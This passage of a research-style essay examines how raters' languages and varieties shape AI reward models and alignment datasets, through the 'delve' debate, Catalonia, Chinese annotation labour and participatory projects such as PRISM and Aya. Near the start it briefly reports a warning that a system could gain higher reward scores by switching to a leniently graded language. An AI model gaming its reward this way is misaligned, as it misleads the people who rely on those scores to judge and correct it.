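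These figures imply errors in both languages. If half the answers were the better ones in their pairs, as in the benchmark, the model must have blocked more than half of the better answers in English and passed at least a third of the worse answers in Ukrainian. English speakers would lose useful answers, and Ukrainian speakers would get less protection from bad ones. Letting bad answers through is probably the more dangerous error for someone with a medical or legal question.

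Leniency makes less difference during training. If a reward model adds the same amount to every Hindi answer, the extra points cancel out when Hindi answers are compared only with each other, so they don't affect what the AI system learns. They do matter if answers in different languages are compared. Zhou and colleagues warn that a system could then earn higher scores by switching languages.

Subtracting a fixed amount for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61 percent on average, so developers could remove much of the bias without hiring new raters.

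The prediction concerned varieties of English, so scores for Hindi don't refute it. If it extended to whole languages, English should score highest, but Zhou and colleagues found that it doesn't. If leniency is an advantage, speakers of less powerful languages get a benefit that Bourdieu's account gives no reason to expect.

If leniency is instead a lower standard of service, the result looks more like inequality, but it can be explained without Bourdieu's theory. French and Italian receive strict grades along with English, and all three have plenty of text to learn from. Accuracy is a safer measure of service than strictness, and the gaps in accuracy mostly follow the amount of text available. A defender of Bourdieu could argue that strict grading is a form of respect, and that lenient grading resembles the leniency of reviewers who praised a paper merely for covering a neglected language.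 But that argument would make any score fit the theory.

### Did chatbots get "delve" from African raters?

In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" that would reverse the prediction. The programmer Willison summarized the argument in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. AI companies hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary. If these raters preferred answers in the English they used at work, their habits would have passed into a product used all over the world.

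Those habits, which would have started with some of the lowest-paid people in the industry, would then have changed how professors speak. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words such as "delve" and "meticulous" abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release.

Hern is right only if the word came from human feedback and not from pretraining text, raters preferred answers containing words like it, and they did so because of the English spoken where they live. The evidence is weaker for each successive condition.

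Human feedback is a plausible source of ChatGPT's overuse of certain words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in medical abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The 21 words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and research abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model wasn't just reproducing the word frequencies in such text.

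Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The version trained on human preferences used "underscore" about 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base version. Of 32 words that other researchers had listed as typical of AI writing, it used 28 more often than the base version did. But it was also trained on example answers and for safety, so human preferences may not explain all of the difference.

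To find out whether raters like such words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length, one of which contained more of these words. Those who passed the attention checks and didn't answer too fast chose that abstract 52.4 percent of the time. This preference is tiny, but in the same two-answer example, with β = 0.1, a model trained on it would give the favored answer 72 percent of the time.

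Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing "delve" and the other best-known AI words from the experiment, because people had begun to react against those words. Their 2024 experiment, with participants in India, did include "delve", and people preferred the alternative when the word appeared in the first sentence. By then, many of them may have associated it with ChatGPT.

The 2025 experiment also did not include Americans or Britons. They might have preferred the same abstracts, perhaps because people skimming an unfamiliar text take formal words as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward suggest this themselves, and also that raters' youth may matter more than where they live. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a later study by Juzek in which a verb meaning something like "emphasize" was among the words GPT-4.1 overused in 24 of 34 languages. That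 pattern is hard to trace to the vocabulary used in Lagos. It could come from a preference learned in English training and carried over into other languages, or from a more general preference for formal writing.

The evidence for the last step, Hern's claim that "delve" is especially African, is poor. Juzek and Ward found no evidence in a set of international English texts that the words ChatGPT overuses belong to any one variety. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most common in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in Nigerian or Ghanaian English. However, Hern had business writing in mind, not news, and the collection includes articles from after ChatGPT's release.

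*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) is the most direct later test, though it covers style in general. It compares Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Between their releases, the data supplier Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Nigeria. Chooi infers that Meta probably used Nigerian raters for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1, which Meta hasn't confirmed.

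Chooi measured how closely the frequencies of two-word sequences in Llama 2's and Llama 3.1's answers matched those in Nigerian and American texts. The two base models were about equally close to each variety. Later training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 also came to use "it is" more often than "it's", as formal Nigerian writing does. Because the base models were so similar, pretraining text probably doesn't explain why the two models moved in opposite directions. But the developers may also have changed the example answers between versions, and the Nigerian and American texts covered different kinds of writing, so they may have differed in formality.

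"Delve" appeared too rarely to support a conclusion. The later-trained Llama 2 used it 7 times and Llama 3.1 12 times, in similar amounts of text. If Nigerian raters were the main source of the word, the model that presumably had no Nigerian raters should have used it less.

If Chooi is right about style, though, raters with little pay or authority influenced how a major American company's model writes, which the standard prediction didn't allow for. Yet the style is the formal English of schools and offices, not Nigerian Pidgin. A Nigerian writer whom Ugwuanyi quotes recalled that teachers flogged many pupils for speaking the vernacular. If raters learned their English under such rules and passed it on, they were spreading a standard as well as their own usage. This would fit Bourdieu's account of schooling quite well, even though the influence would have run in the opposite direction from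 the one he expected.

If the raters did change the world's written English, this brought them little respect and made readers less trusting of people who write like them. In 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, and many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. Hern sympathized with African writers, but called it "the final indignity" that their English might now sound like a machine's. Ugwuanyi objects that this treats sounding African as undesirable.

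Chooi proposes a cleaner experiment. Researchers would train identical models on the same example answers, then collect feedback from speakers of different varieties of English. If every group received the same instructions, any difference between the finished models would have to come from the raters. The experiment would also show whether Americans, given the same choices, would have picked "delve" too.

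## Does the theory hold where English is not the language of power?

The dispute over "delve" was about which kind of English had shaped ChatGPT. Catalonia lacked the unified language market that Bourdieu usually assumed, and in China many people who judge AI outputs probably need no English. Testing the five predictions in these places requires defining "the prestigious variety" as whichever way of speaking local institutions reward.

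### Prestige without schooling

Catalonia led Spain's industrialization in the nineteenth century and has remained one of its richest regions. But the Spanish state favored Castilian (Spanish), and under Francisco Franco's dictatorship it kept Catalan out of schools and public life. Woolard explains that knowing Catalan then had no direct value in the job market. Many Catalan speakers were nevertheless professionals or business owners, while Castilian-speaking migrants from other parts of Spain mostly did industrial work.

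In Bourdieu's account, people learn to respect the language of the powerful mainly at school, so Catalans should have learned there to admire Castilian. Woolard tested this in 1980, before Catalan became a language of instruction, by playing recordings to secondary school students, including some of the same person speaking both languages. Students rated that person higher on traits such as intelligence, leadership and cultivation when the recording was in Catalan, whatever the students' first language.

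This result supports Bourdieu's claim that a language is worth what its speakers are worth, but not his claim that schools establish a language's prestige. Catalan had become prestigious because it was associated with well-off people, even though the state and the schools favored Spanish. The English of well-paid engineers could gain prestige in the same way, even if no developer tested for it.

### What happened when schools taught in Catalan

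Catalonia regained its autonomy in 1979. A 1983 law required schools to teach partly in Catalan, and by 1993 most taught mainly in it, at least officially. The regional government also began requiring proof of Catalan for public-sector jobs. Younger people could meet this requirement by finishing compulsory school in Catalonia.

In *The Catalan Premium*, Rendon used census data from 1991 and 1996 to estimate that people who could read and speak Catalan were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have a job than otherwise similar people who could not. For people who could write it, the difference was 2 to 6 points. Woolard stresses that people born elsewhere in Spain gained at least as much as people born in Catalonia. Bourdieu would not have expected this, because he thought that people who learned a prestigious language outside the home could rarely profit from it.

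However, people reported their own knowledge of Catalan, and those with good jobs may have been readier to claim it. Castilian speakers have also often told interviewers that they began using Catalan after starting a job, so in those cases the job led to the Catalan.

A school reform gives better evidence of cause, because children's exposure to it depended on when they were born, which they didn't choose. In *Bilingual Schooling and Earnings*, Cappellari and Di Paolo (2018) compared people who had spent different numbers of years in school under the 1983 law. Each extra year of bilingual teaching raised earnings by 1.4 percent, on top of the roughly 6.5 percent that any year of school brought. The same analysis found no such effect in monolingual parts of Spain. People from less educated, non-Catalan families were among those who gained most, while people from more educated Catalan families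 gained nothing. The reform had no effect on whether people had jobs, which is a reason to be cautious about Rendon's employment premium.

The pattern of who gained fits human capital theory at least as well as Bourdieu's. Castilian-speaking children acquired a skill they wouldn't have learned at home, and employers paid for it. Woolard also describes a 2012 study of immigrants and their children, in which being able to write Catalan was associated with 18 percent higher monthly earnings, but only among more educated people. She points out that if employers had used written Catalan as a sign of the right background, it should also have raised earnings for people with little schooling, whose jobs seldom involve writing. Rewarding it in those jobs would have been like demanding polished English for a task that doesn't need it.

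One classroom study supports Bourdieu better. In the 2000s and early 2010s, adults who wanted civil service posts took advanced Catalan courses, and the anthropologist Susan Frekko observed one such class. Middle-class Castilian speakers, some of whom hardly spoke Catalan, got better final grades than working-class people who had spoken it all their lives. Frekko's explanation was that the middle-class students already knew how to handle written language in the way schools reward. An English test for raters could likewise favor a well-schooled second-language speaker over a native speaker who left school early.

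### Can a government change what a language is worth?

Woolard takes up an objection by the sociologist Craig Calhoun, who argued in 1993 that Bourdieu assumed more stability than he had shown. Bourdieu's account works best if schools, employers and the state rank people in much the same way, so that advantage in one carries over to the others and passes to the next generation. Calhoun thought Bourdieu should have demonstrated this agreement. In Catalonia these institutions disagreed for decades, and a regional parliament then changed the value of a language within about twenty years.

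The spread of Catalan also goes against Bourdieu's view that a form of culture loses power as more people acquire it. Woolard repeated her experiment in 1987 and, with fewer students, in 2007. Far more young people knew Catalan by 2007, yet its prestige seemed to have risen. This fits her comparison of languages with currencies, which gain value as more people use them. (Catalan's rise also affected newcomers from abroad. *International non-Catalan speakers in Catalonia* examines how dominant languages lose value as capital when they have to compete with it.)

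Students' attitudes changed in two ways that Bourdieu would have expected to go together. In 1987 they tended to call Catalan people refined, whereas by 2007 more of them called the language refined. This is misrecognition beginning to form, since a judgment about speakers had become a judgment about their language. Castilian-speaking students in 1987 had often told Woolard that they were ashamed of their poor Catalan, but in 2007 none mentioned shame. The 2007 students had grown up hearing teachers and friends speak Catalan as a second language, and many couldn't tell who had learned it at home.

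People can therefore believe that one language is naturally finer without feeling excluded from it, if they have a realistic chance to learn it. The remaining disadvantage falls on those who use little Catalan, who are more likely than before to be working-class or from abroad.

### Who rates for Chinese laboratories?

China differs from Catalonia because its main national language has a state, schools and a huge economy behind it. Chinese laboratories also make the leading open-weight models of late 2026, which anyone can download and run. If people everywhere need English to take part in AI development, raters for these laboratories should need it too.

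Between 2019 and January 2024, Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) visited eleven companies and labeling centers across China for *Global data empires* and held 192 interviews, 102 of them with annotators and their supervisors. The annotators were mainly middle-aged women, people with disabilities and students on vocational placements. Large technology companies sent the work to poorer inland provinces and seldom abroad. It often went to centers of 50 to 100 people that served only one company.

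Much of this work is labeling images for driverless cars. *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, a Sixth Tone essay from the same research, also describes workers scoring conversations on whether the replies fit human values and social judgment. The conversations are presumably in Chinese, since companies at one center gave priority to women with little education.

Workers at company centers earned a base salary of 1,500 yuan a month (about $209, or $1.30 an hour over a 160-hour month), plus bonuses for each piece of work. Wu and colleagues report similar pay, little more than a dollar an hour, at outsourcing centers in poorer countries that work for American and European companies. The Chinese workers are paid no better, although they speak the main language of the world's second-largest economy.

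Other workers earn much more for work that is probably also in Chinese. According to Yicai Global's *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment*, a government-backed scheme in Shanghai has supplied more than 1,600 "AI trainers" to companies, with median incomes of 150,000 to 200,000 yuan a year. That is at least three times the maximum a full-time annotator could earn at one inland subcontractor. The jobs may differ a good deal, but the gap fits the prediction that location and credentials affect pay more than language does.

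Alibaba and ByteDance also run platforms for professionals. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that they pay teachers, engineers, writers and others 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70) for tasks that can take hours. These workers can't easily look for better pay abroad. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, notes that people in China can't use American platforms and risk losing their accounts if they get around the block. It adds that Chinese platforms often pay only after someone has checked and accepted the work.

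Hiring depends on education, but this fieldwork shows no sign that it depends on English. One large labeling company chose people for mathematics tasks by their marks in the national exam, and preferred language or literature graduates for writing dialogue in the style of animated characters. The preference for language or literature graduates suits the task. Selection by exam marks looks more like Arrow's filter, although people who did well in a mathematics exam may also be better at checking mathematics.

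It is harder to find out who rated a particular model. DeepSeek has claimed to have only 32 annotators. Casilli, Le Bonniec and Posada (2025), in *The Human Cost of DeepSeek*, object that the company presents data workers as expert researchers and leaves out the low-paid, publicly subsidized labor behind Chinese AI. Both accounts could be partly true if DeepSeek counted only its own staff and got its other annotations from suppliers or other companies' models. If Casilli and colleagues are right, the prestige of a small team has hidden the work of many low-paid workers, which is close to what Bourdieu meant by symbolic capital.

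### Does public money buy a say over the criteria?

Local governments paid for much of this industry. One community in Guizhou, which the state had created to resettle villagers from the mountains, gave a technology company three years of free space and further subsidies after that. Sixth Tone reports that when orders ran out, workers could collect 50 yuan a day for attending training that was only basic labeling practice, which kept them available until the next orders came.

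In return, the community got jobs and some say over who would do them. It asked the company to favor women in difficult circumstances, and the community secretary picked the local "young person who had studied best" to manage the center. The money increased the supply of raters, but there is no sign that the community helped decide what counted as a correct label. The company's headquarters on the coast distributed the tasks.

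National policy has a similar emphasis. The *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, supports labeling bases and promising labeling companies but doesn't say which labeling techniques to use. It describes a future industry of highly educated people, whose backgrounds differ from those of the women in Guizhou. According to Novaknown, China's National Data Administration called in June 2026 for more industry experts to take part in annotation, including for reinforcement learning.

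The central government does have authority over criteria, through law rather than subsidies. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI companies to write clear, specific annotation guidelines, train their annotators and check outputs for political sensitivity. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that regulators still concentrate on whether AI output complies with state content rules. A Chinese rater who follows a company's instructions on political subjects may therefore be applying the state's criteria. The company probably has much more freedom to decide whether a reply should be warm or brisk.

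This is power over language, but not necessarily misrecognition. Wu and colleagues describe Chinese technology companies as "dancing with shackles", encouraged to innovate while the state watches them closely. People who think of a rule as a shackle haven't mistaken it for a fact about good writing. But the phrase describes companies, and a rater who sees only the finished guidelines may not know which rules came from the state.

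The same distinction applies to publicly funded model programs elsewhere, such as SEA-LION in Singapore, BharatGen in India and Falcon in the United Arab Emirates. Paying people to rate answers in Tamil or Malay creates demand for speakers of those languages, but it gives them authority only if they can also choose the questions, write the criteria and reject a translated benchmark that doesn't suit them. A program that hired hundreds of local raters to apply an American rubric would spend its money locally without changing the standard used to judge answers.

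### How judgments made in English reach Chinese models

People at major AI companies told Wu and colleagues that data rules had created "double walls", which kept foreign data out of China and Chinese data in. By 2026, Chinese laboratories were nonetheless buying foreign data on a large scale. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. This figure is very rough, since the newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to two entrepreneurs in the business who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter also reports that Mercor, whose job ads appeared earlier in this report, gets about 2 percent of its revenue from Chinese laboratories, while another firm, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million a year from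 Chinese customers. In *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, Palazzolo describes similar business at Appen, an Australian company.

None of these reports mentions the language of the work. Tencent wanted training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, subjects in which experts often write in English. If American firms use their usual experts, much of the data is probably in English. That would give people hired for their English some influence over Chinese models, even though nobody in a Guizhou labeling center needs English.

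Politicians may close this route. In the New York Post's report on the trade, a US congressman warned that data firms must give up their Chinese customers if they want government contracts. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded with *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026). As Calhoun's objection would suggest, an English-speaking expert's value to a Chinese laboratory depends partly on political decisions unrelated to language.

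Chinese models can also pick up the style of American models by training on their answers, including whatever the American companies' raters preferred. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts think this isn't the only reason for the companies' progress. Researchers at Alibaba openly did something similar when they used Anthropic's Claude to write rubrics for creative writing.

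### Reward models made for Chinese

Some researchers in China have tried to build a Chinese standard instead of borrowing one. *Cheems* (2025), by a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, argues that most reward-model research centers on English and relies on machine-made data. The team built a benchmark using only human judgments and found that existing open reward models had serious trouble predicting what people preferred in Chinese. It then trained its own reward model on a large set of preferences that people and machines had labeled together, and this model outperformed the others on the benchmark.

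That result shows that the existing models were missing something, but it doesn't show what. They may have learned English tastes that Chinese readers don't share, or they may have been trained on too little good Chinese. The new model also had an advantage because the same team designed its training data and the test. To separate taste from familiarity, researchers could ask bilingual people to compare the same answers in both languages. If their choices changed with the language, a reward model trained on English preferences would misjudge Chinese answers even if it could process Chinese perfectly.

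Chinese data alone isn't enough, either. *COIG-P* (2025) used existing Chinese preference datasets to train a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2. The model's overall score on a Chinese-language test fell from 4.96 to 4.75 after training on one dataset, Zhihu-RLHF-3k, and to 3.54 after training on another, CVALUES. Scores for answers to open questions fell with both datasets, while writing scores barely changed with the first and fell with the second. The researchers also wanted a small Chinese reward model because they saw reliance on very large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude, as an obstacle to making Chinese datasets. Without a Chinese reward model, a team making Chinese data might let an American model decide which Chinese answer is better.

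Both papers are in English, including the one that criticizes research for centering on English. Chinese laboratories also seek recognition on tests that American developers use. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports results on MMLU and GPQA, the English exam questions mentioned earlier, and on tests in Chinese.

Customers abroad give Chinese companies another reason to care about English. AP (2026) reported in July that Chinese models were gaining users in the United States because they were cheap, open and capable. *AI Trends in China 2026*, an overview by the recruitment firm Second Talent (2026), says Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. This figure measures use better than prestige, since many developers probably choose the models to save money. But a company with that many foreign users would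 want good English ratings even if nobody thought English superior, as the customer explanation predicted.

### One market or several?

Raters sell their labor in at least two markets. A woman in Guizhou can't sell her judgments on Outlier, and Mercor's English requirements don't affect her wages. Data moves between the two markets more easily than workers do, because a Chinese laboratory can buy American experts' judgments or learn from an American model. The market for scientific recognition is closest to the unified market Bourdieu assumed, with English ranked highest in both China and the United States.

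The predictions therefore need separate answers, and several have none yet.

| Prediction | Catalonia | Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Weak support: Catalan helps people get public-sector jobs, but mostly because the law requires it | Fails for English; companies select by exams and degrees, which may or may not track good judgment |
| Pay | Mixed: Catalan raised wages, but most of all for people Bourdieu expected to miss out | Partly supported: pay varies widely within one language, apparently with location and credentials; scarcity untested |
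| Criteria | Not comparable: an elected parliament changed which language schools and public employers required | Partly supported: companies and the state set the rules, but the rule-writers' backgrounds are unknown |
| Acceptance | Mixed: more students thought Catalan naturally refined, but they stopped feeling ashamed | Untested among raters |
| Standard | Supported for listeners, who rated the same person higher in Catalan | Needs a test within Chinese |

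A test of the last prediction would resemble the one for African American Language. Researchers could take answers that people had written in Cantonese, pair them with versions in standard written Chinese, and compare the scores from a reward model trained on Chinese preferences. They would also have to test the starting model, since it was probably trained on far more standard Chinese than written Cantonese. If training on human preferences widened the score gap between the two versions, that would support Bourdieu's account in a case that doesn't involve English.

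## Does gathering judgments in more languages change who decides?

Chinese laboratories hire in China, so they can get judgments from people who know no English. Western developers and universities have tried to widen participation by inviting people in many countries to rate answers, write examples or vote on principles. Whether these people are listened to, in Bourdieu's sense, depends partly on whether they also chose the questions and criteria, and whether any model changed as a result.

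### PRISM: 75 countries, one language

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate their answers in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, including something controversial where they lived, and wrote short principles for how an AI should behave. The researchers gave them no definition of a good answer, so in Coyne's terms they supplied evidence of their own views. They had far more say over questions and criteria than InstructGPT's raters, but they had to use English. All participants were English speakers, and the pool still leaned toward white, Western and educated people.

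Preferences varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small panel choosing one model for everyone. Panels drawn from a single group, such as men, tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that did well for the population as a whole, but non-white participants would have been better off with a representative panel. No choice pleased everyone, and even the most popular model among Americans was their first choice only 45 percent of the time when they saw it with up to three others.

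Before seeing any answers, participants largely agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided over whether an AI should match their values (average 54). Bourdieu would have expected fluency to be widely valued, though the survey data don't show whose English participants considered fluent.

The researchers used the ratings to compare existing models and did not train a new one. They call the participation "thin", because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work don't usually share in the profits.

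### Community Alignment: five languages, with instructions in English

Meta's researchers went further with languages in Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) and expanded with a second round of collection in late 2025. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers told raters to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

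Raters wrote some of the prompts. For the rest, a Llama model generated 1,146 prompts in English on topics the researchers had picked, and professionals translated them. Llama also generated all the answers.

The instructions stayed in English, however. The data supplier screened applicants for some knowledge of English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so that its managers could check quality in every country. A Hindi speaker who knew no English therefore couldn't tell Meta which of two Hindi answers she preferred. As in the entry prediction's example of the Tamil poetry judge, raters needed a skill that the judging itself didn't require. But this isn't evidence of misrecognition, because Zhang and colleagues gave an administrative reason for the rule and warned that the results might not represent places where people don't speak English.

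They also suspected that the rule made it harder to recruit less educated people. In each of the five countries, about three quarters or more of the raters had a post-secondary qualification. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks, some of which graded the written explanations. Someone who judged Hindi carefully but wrote clumsy English could have failed the checks on explanations, which were meant to catch careless raters.

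The supplier set pay by education and country, from $28 to $90 an hour. This matches the prediction that those two factors would affect pay most, although paying ordinary local wages would produce the same formula.

### Do people differ more between countries or within them?

For a separate survey, the polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. They read everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four answers. A Llama model had written one without special instructions, and the other three expressed different values, such as tradition or individual freedom. Translators put nearly all the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but half the Indian participants read it in English.

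Zhang and colleagues found large differences within each country but similar distributions across countries. Earlier surveys found that the same values differed a good deal between countries, but they asked about subjects like God and abortion. If Zhang and colleagues' finding holds for everyday chat, a developer could recruit in 50 countries and still miss much of the variety within each. Screening for English could make that worse if people who don't know English have different tastes.

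That finding leaves out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, and countries differed in how often people chose it. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35, while picking at random would give 25. The model's default manner seems to have suited Americans best. Translation may have made the answer less appealing elsewhere, but many Indians read it in the original English.

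Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and found that their English answers matched the values of only 41 percent of the people surveyed. To test whether this limits what a model can learn, they had an AI judge pick the more traditional answers to PRISM's prompts, then trained a small model on those choices. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the untrained model's 56 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected if training had no effect. When the judge chose among four deliberately different answers written by a single model, the figure was 81 percent. Even if raters can say whatever they like, whoever supplies the answers can therefore limit their influence.

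None of these training experiments used the 233,319 human comparisons. Meta's researchers released the data but left open whether models trained on it would better serve Brazilians or Indians.

### Aya: volunteers who wrote the answers

The research arm of the AI company Cohere worked with unpaid volunteers, who wrote training examples themselves. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. They produced 204,114 questions and answers in 65 languages, only about 2 percent of them in English, and also edited and rated existing examples. Models learn to imitate such examples before the preference stage, so Aya didn't create a reward model.

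Volunteers had a real say over what went into the dataset. The coordinator for Telugu, a language of southern India, made sure it included as many Sathakams as the team could find. Chatbots barely understood these traditional poems, which are taught in schools. Contributors also challenged the organizers' ideas about which varieties were languages and which were dialects.

The volunteers had no say in the choice of model. The organizers started with the 101 languages that an existing model, mT5, could handle. Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, wasn't on the list, but volunteers contributed so much of it that the dataset included it anyway. According to *Aya Model* (2024), the developers trained their model on 199,500 of the dataset's examples, covering 64 languages. They left out the Wolof examples because Wolof wasn't one of the model's training languages.

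Even so, Aya is the clearest case here of wide participation feeding directly into a released model. But the volunteers' work was a tiny part of the data the project released. A companion collection has 513 million examples, about 2,500 for every one that a volunteer wrote or edited, and most of them came from translating existing datasets or applying templates to them.

### Letting the public write the principles

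For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They chose the sample to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. This process came closer to sharing authority over the criteria than rating does, but it included only one country.

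The process required more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule. Software sorted participants into two groups by opinion, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group expected to agree with it by the share of the other. The cutoff was 0.723, or about 85 percent support in each group if support was equal. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 70 percent in the other scores only 0.67 and fails. This rule protects each opinion group from the other, but it would not protect a linguistic minority scattered across both.

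The organizers made many choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense and rules a chatbot couldn't follow, such as reporting crimes, and merged similar statements by hand. They set the cutoff so that the result would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues documented these decisions and published the data, so outsiders can check them.

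They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated whether either model followed individual principles. The public's model was for research, but Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024.

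In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025, it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge answers and had compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI decided which differences justified a change and revised some parts of the document accordingly.

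| Exercise | What participants decided | What organizers decided | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Topics, ratings, their own principles | Which models supplied the answers | None trained |
| Community Alignment | Ratings and some prompts | Other prompts, source of the answers, quality checks | Left to later users of the data |
| Aya | Questions and answers | Which languages to train on | Released model, without Wolof |
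| Anthropic's public constitution | Proposals and votes | Starting statements, cutoff, final wording | Research model, and one principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Opinions on answers | Which revisions to accept | Revised Model Spec |

### Judges that grade many languages by English rubrics

Recruiting people in dozens of languages is slow, so researchers also build multilingual AI judges from machine-written data. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, started from 1,000 English rubrics that had been created with GPT-4 for an earlier judge. For each rubric, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five questions in each of French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. It then wrote five answers to each question, from poor to excellent, with English comments explaining the scores. The researchers paired better answers with worse ones for comparison. A finished judge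 can therefore read a question and answer in Greek, but by default it applies an English rubric and explains its decision in English. Training on translated comments gave poor results.

The largest M-Prometheus judge was right 77 percent of the time on MM-Eval, whose questions come mostly from native speakers, compared with 68 percent for the Qwen model it was built on and 72 percent for GPT-4o. But it did slightly worse than the Qwen model on M-RewardBench, which consists of translated English questions.

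Pombal and colleagues found a similar split when they compared translated training data with data that Claude had written directly in three languages besides English. Training on translated data scored higher on M-RewardBench (78.2 percent against 76.9), while training on data written in each language scored higher on MM-Eval (64.8 against 62.8). On MM-Eval, adding translations left the judge slightly worse than training on English alone. The differences are small, but they suggest that a translated test such as M-RewardBench can make translated training data look better than it is.

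*mR3*, which covers 72 languages, relied more on existing data, including human preferences. Where a dataset had no rubric, GPT-4.1 wrote one in English. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then produced the reasoning that mR3 learned to imitate. To find out which language worked best, the researchers made three matched versions of the data. One had rubrics and reasoning in English, another had translated rubrics and English reasoning, and the third had both in the language of the question.

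Using English throughout produced the most accurate judgments, but training in the question's own language brought the largest improvement. After that training, mR3's judgments in those languages were better than the original model's in English. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual quality of mR3's reasoning in their own languages 2.78 out of 3, and the original model's 2.06. Several preferred mR3's reasoning in their own language to reasoning in English because it captured nuances better. Models are trained on more English text, so a developer has a practical reason to use English even without believing it is a better language.

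### Does translation carry the criteria with it?

A translated rubric keeps its author's priorities. If GPT-4.1 writes a rubric that rewards concise, personal condolence letters, the Korean translation will reward the same qualities. The native speakers rated mR3's rubrics highly plausible, at 2.93 out of 3, but they might have chosen other criteria if they had written the rubrics themselves.

The researchers also kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B reached the correct verdict in all three versions. This made the comparison between languages fair, but it also discarded every case in which reasoning in Korean led to a different verdict from reasoning in English. Many of those cases were probably mistakes, though any that reflected a genuine difference in standards were discarded too.

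Some translation problems are easier to see, as when a translation program turned the options in Aya's test question "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary" into the Spanish for "discouraged or tired". Professional editors corrected this and similar errors in 200 questions, in six languages. Reviewers had already chosen those questions from an English set, leaving out any that depended on local knowledge. This makes the test useful for comparing languages, but it also means a Telugu speaker's knowledge of Sathakams wouldn't count.

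Many criteria apply across languages, such as whether a sum is correct or whether an answer addresses the question. English criteria are more likely to cause problems for tone, politeness and literary form, where Bourdieu's theory is also most relevant.

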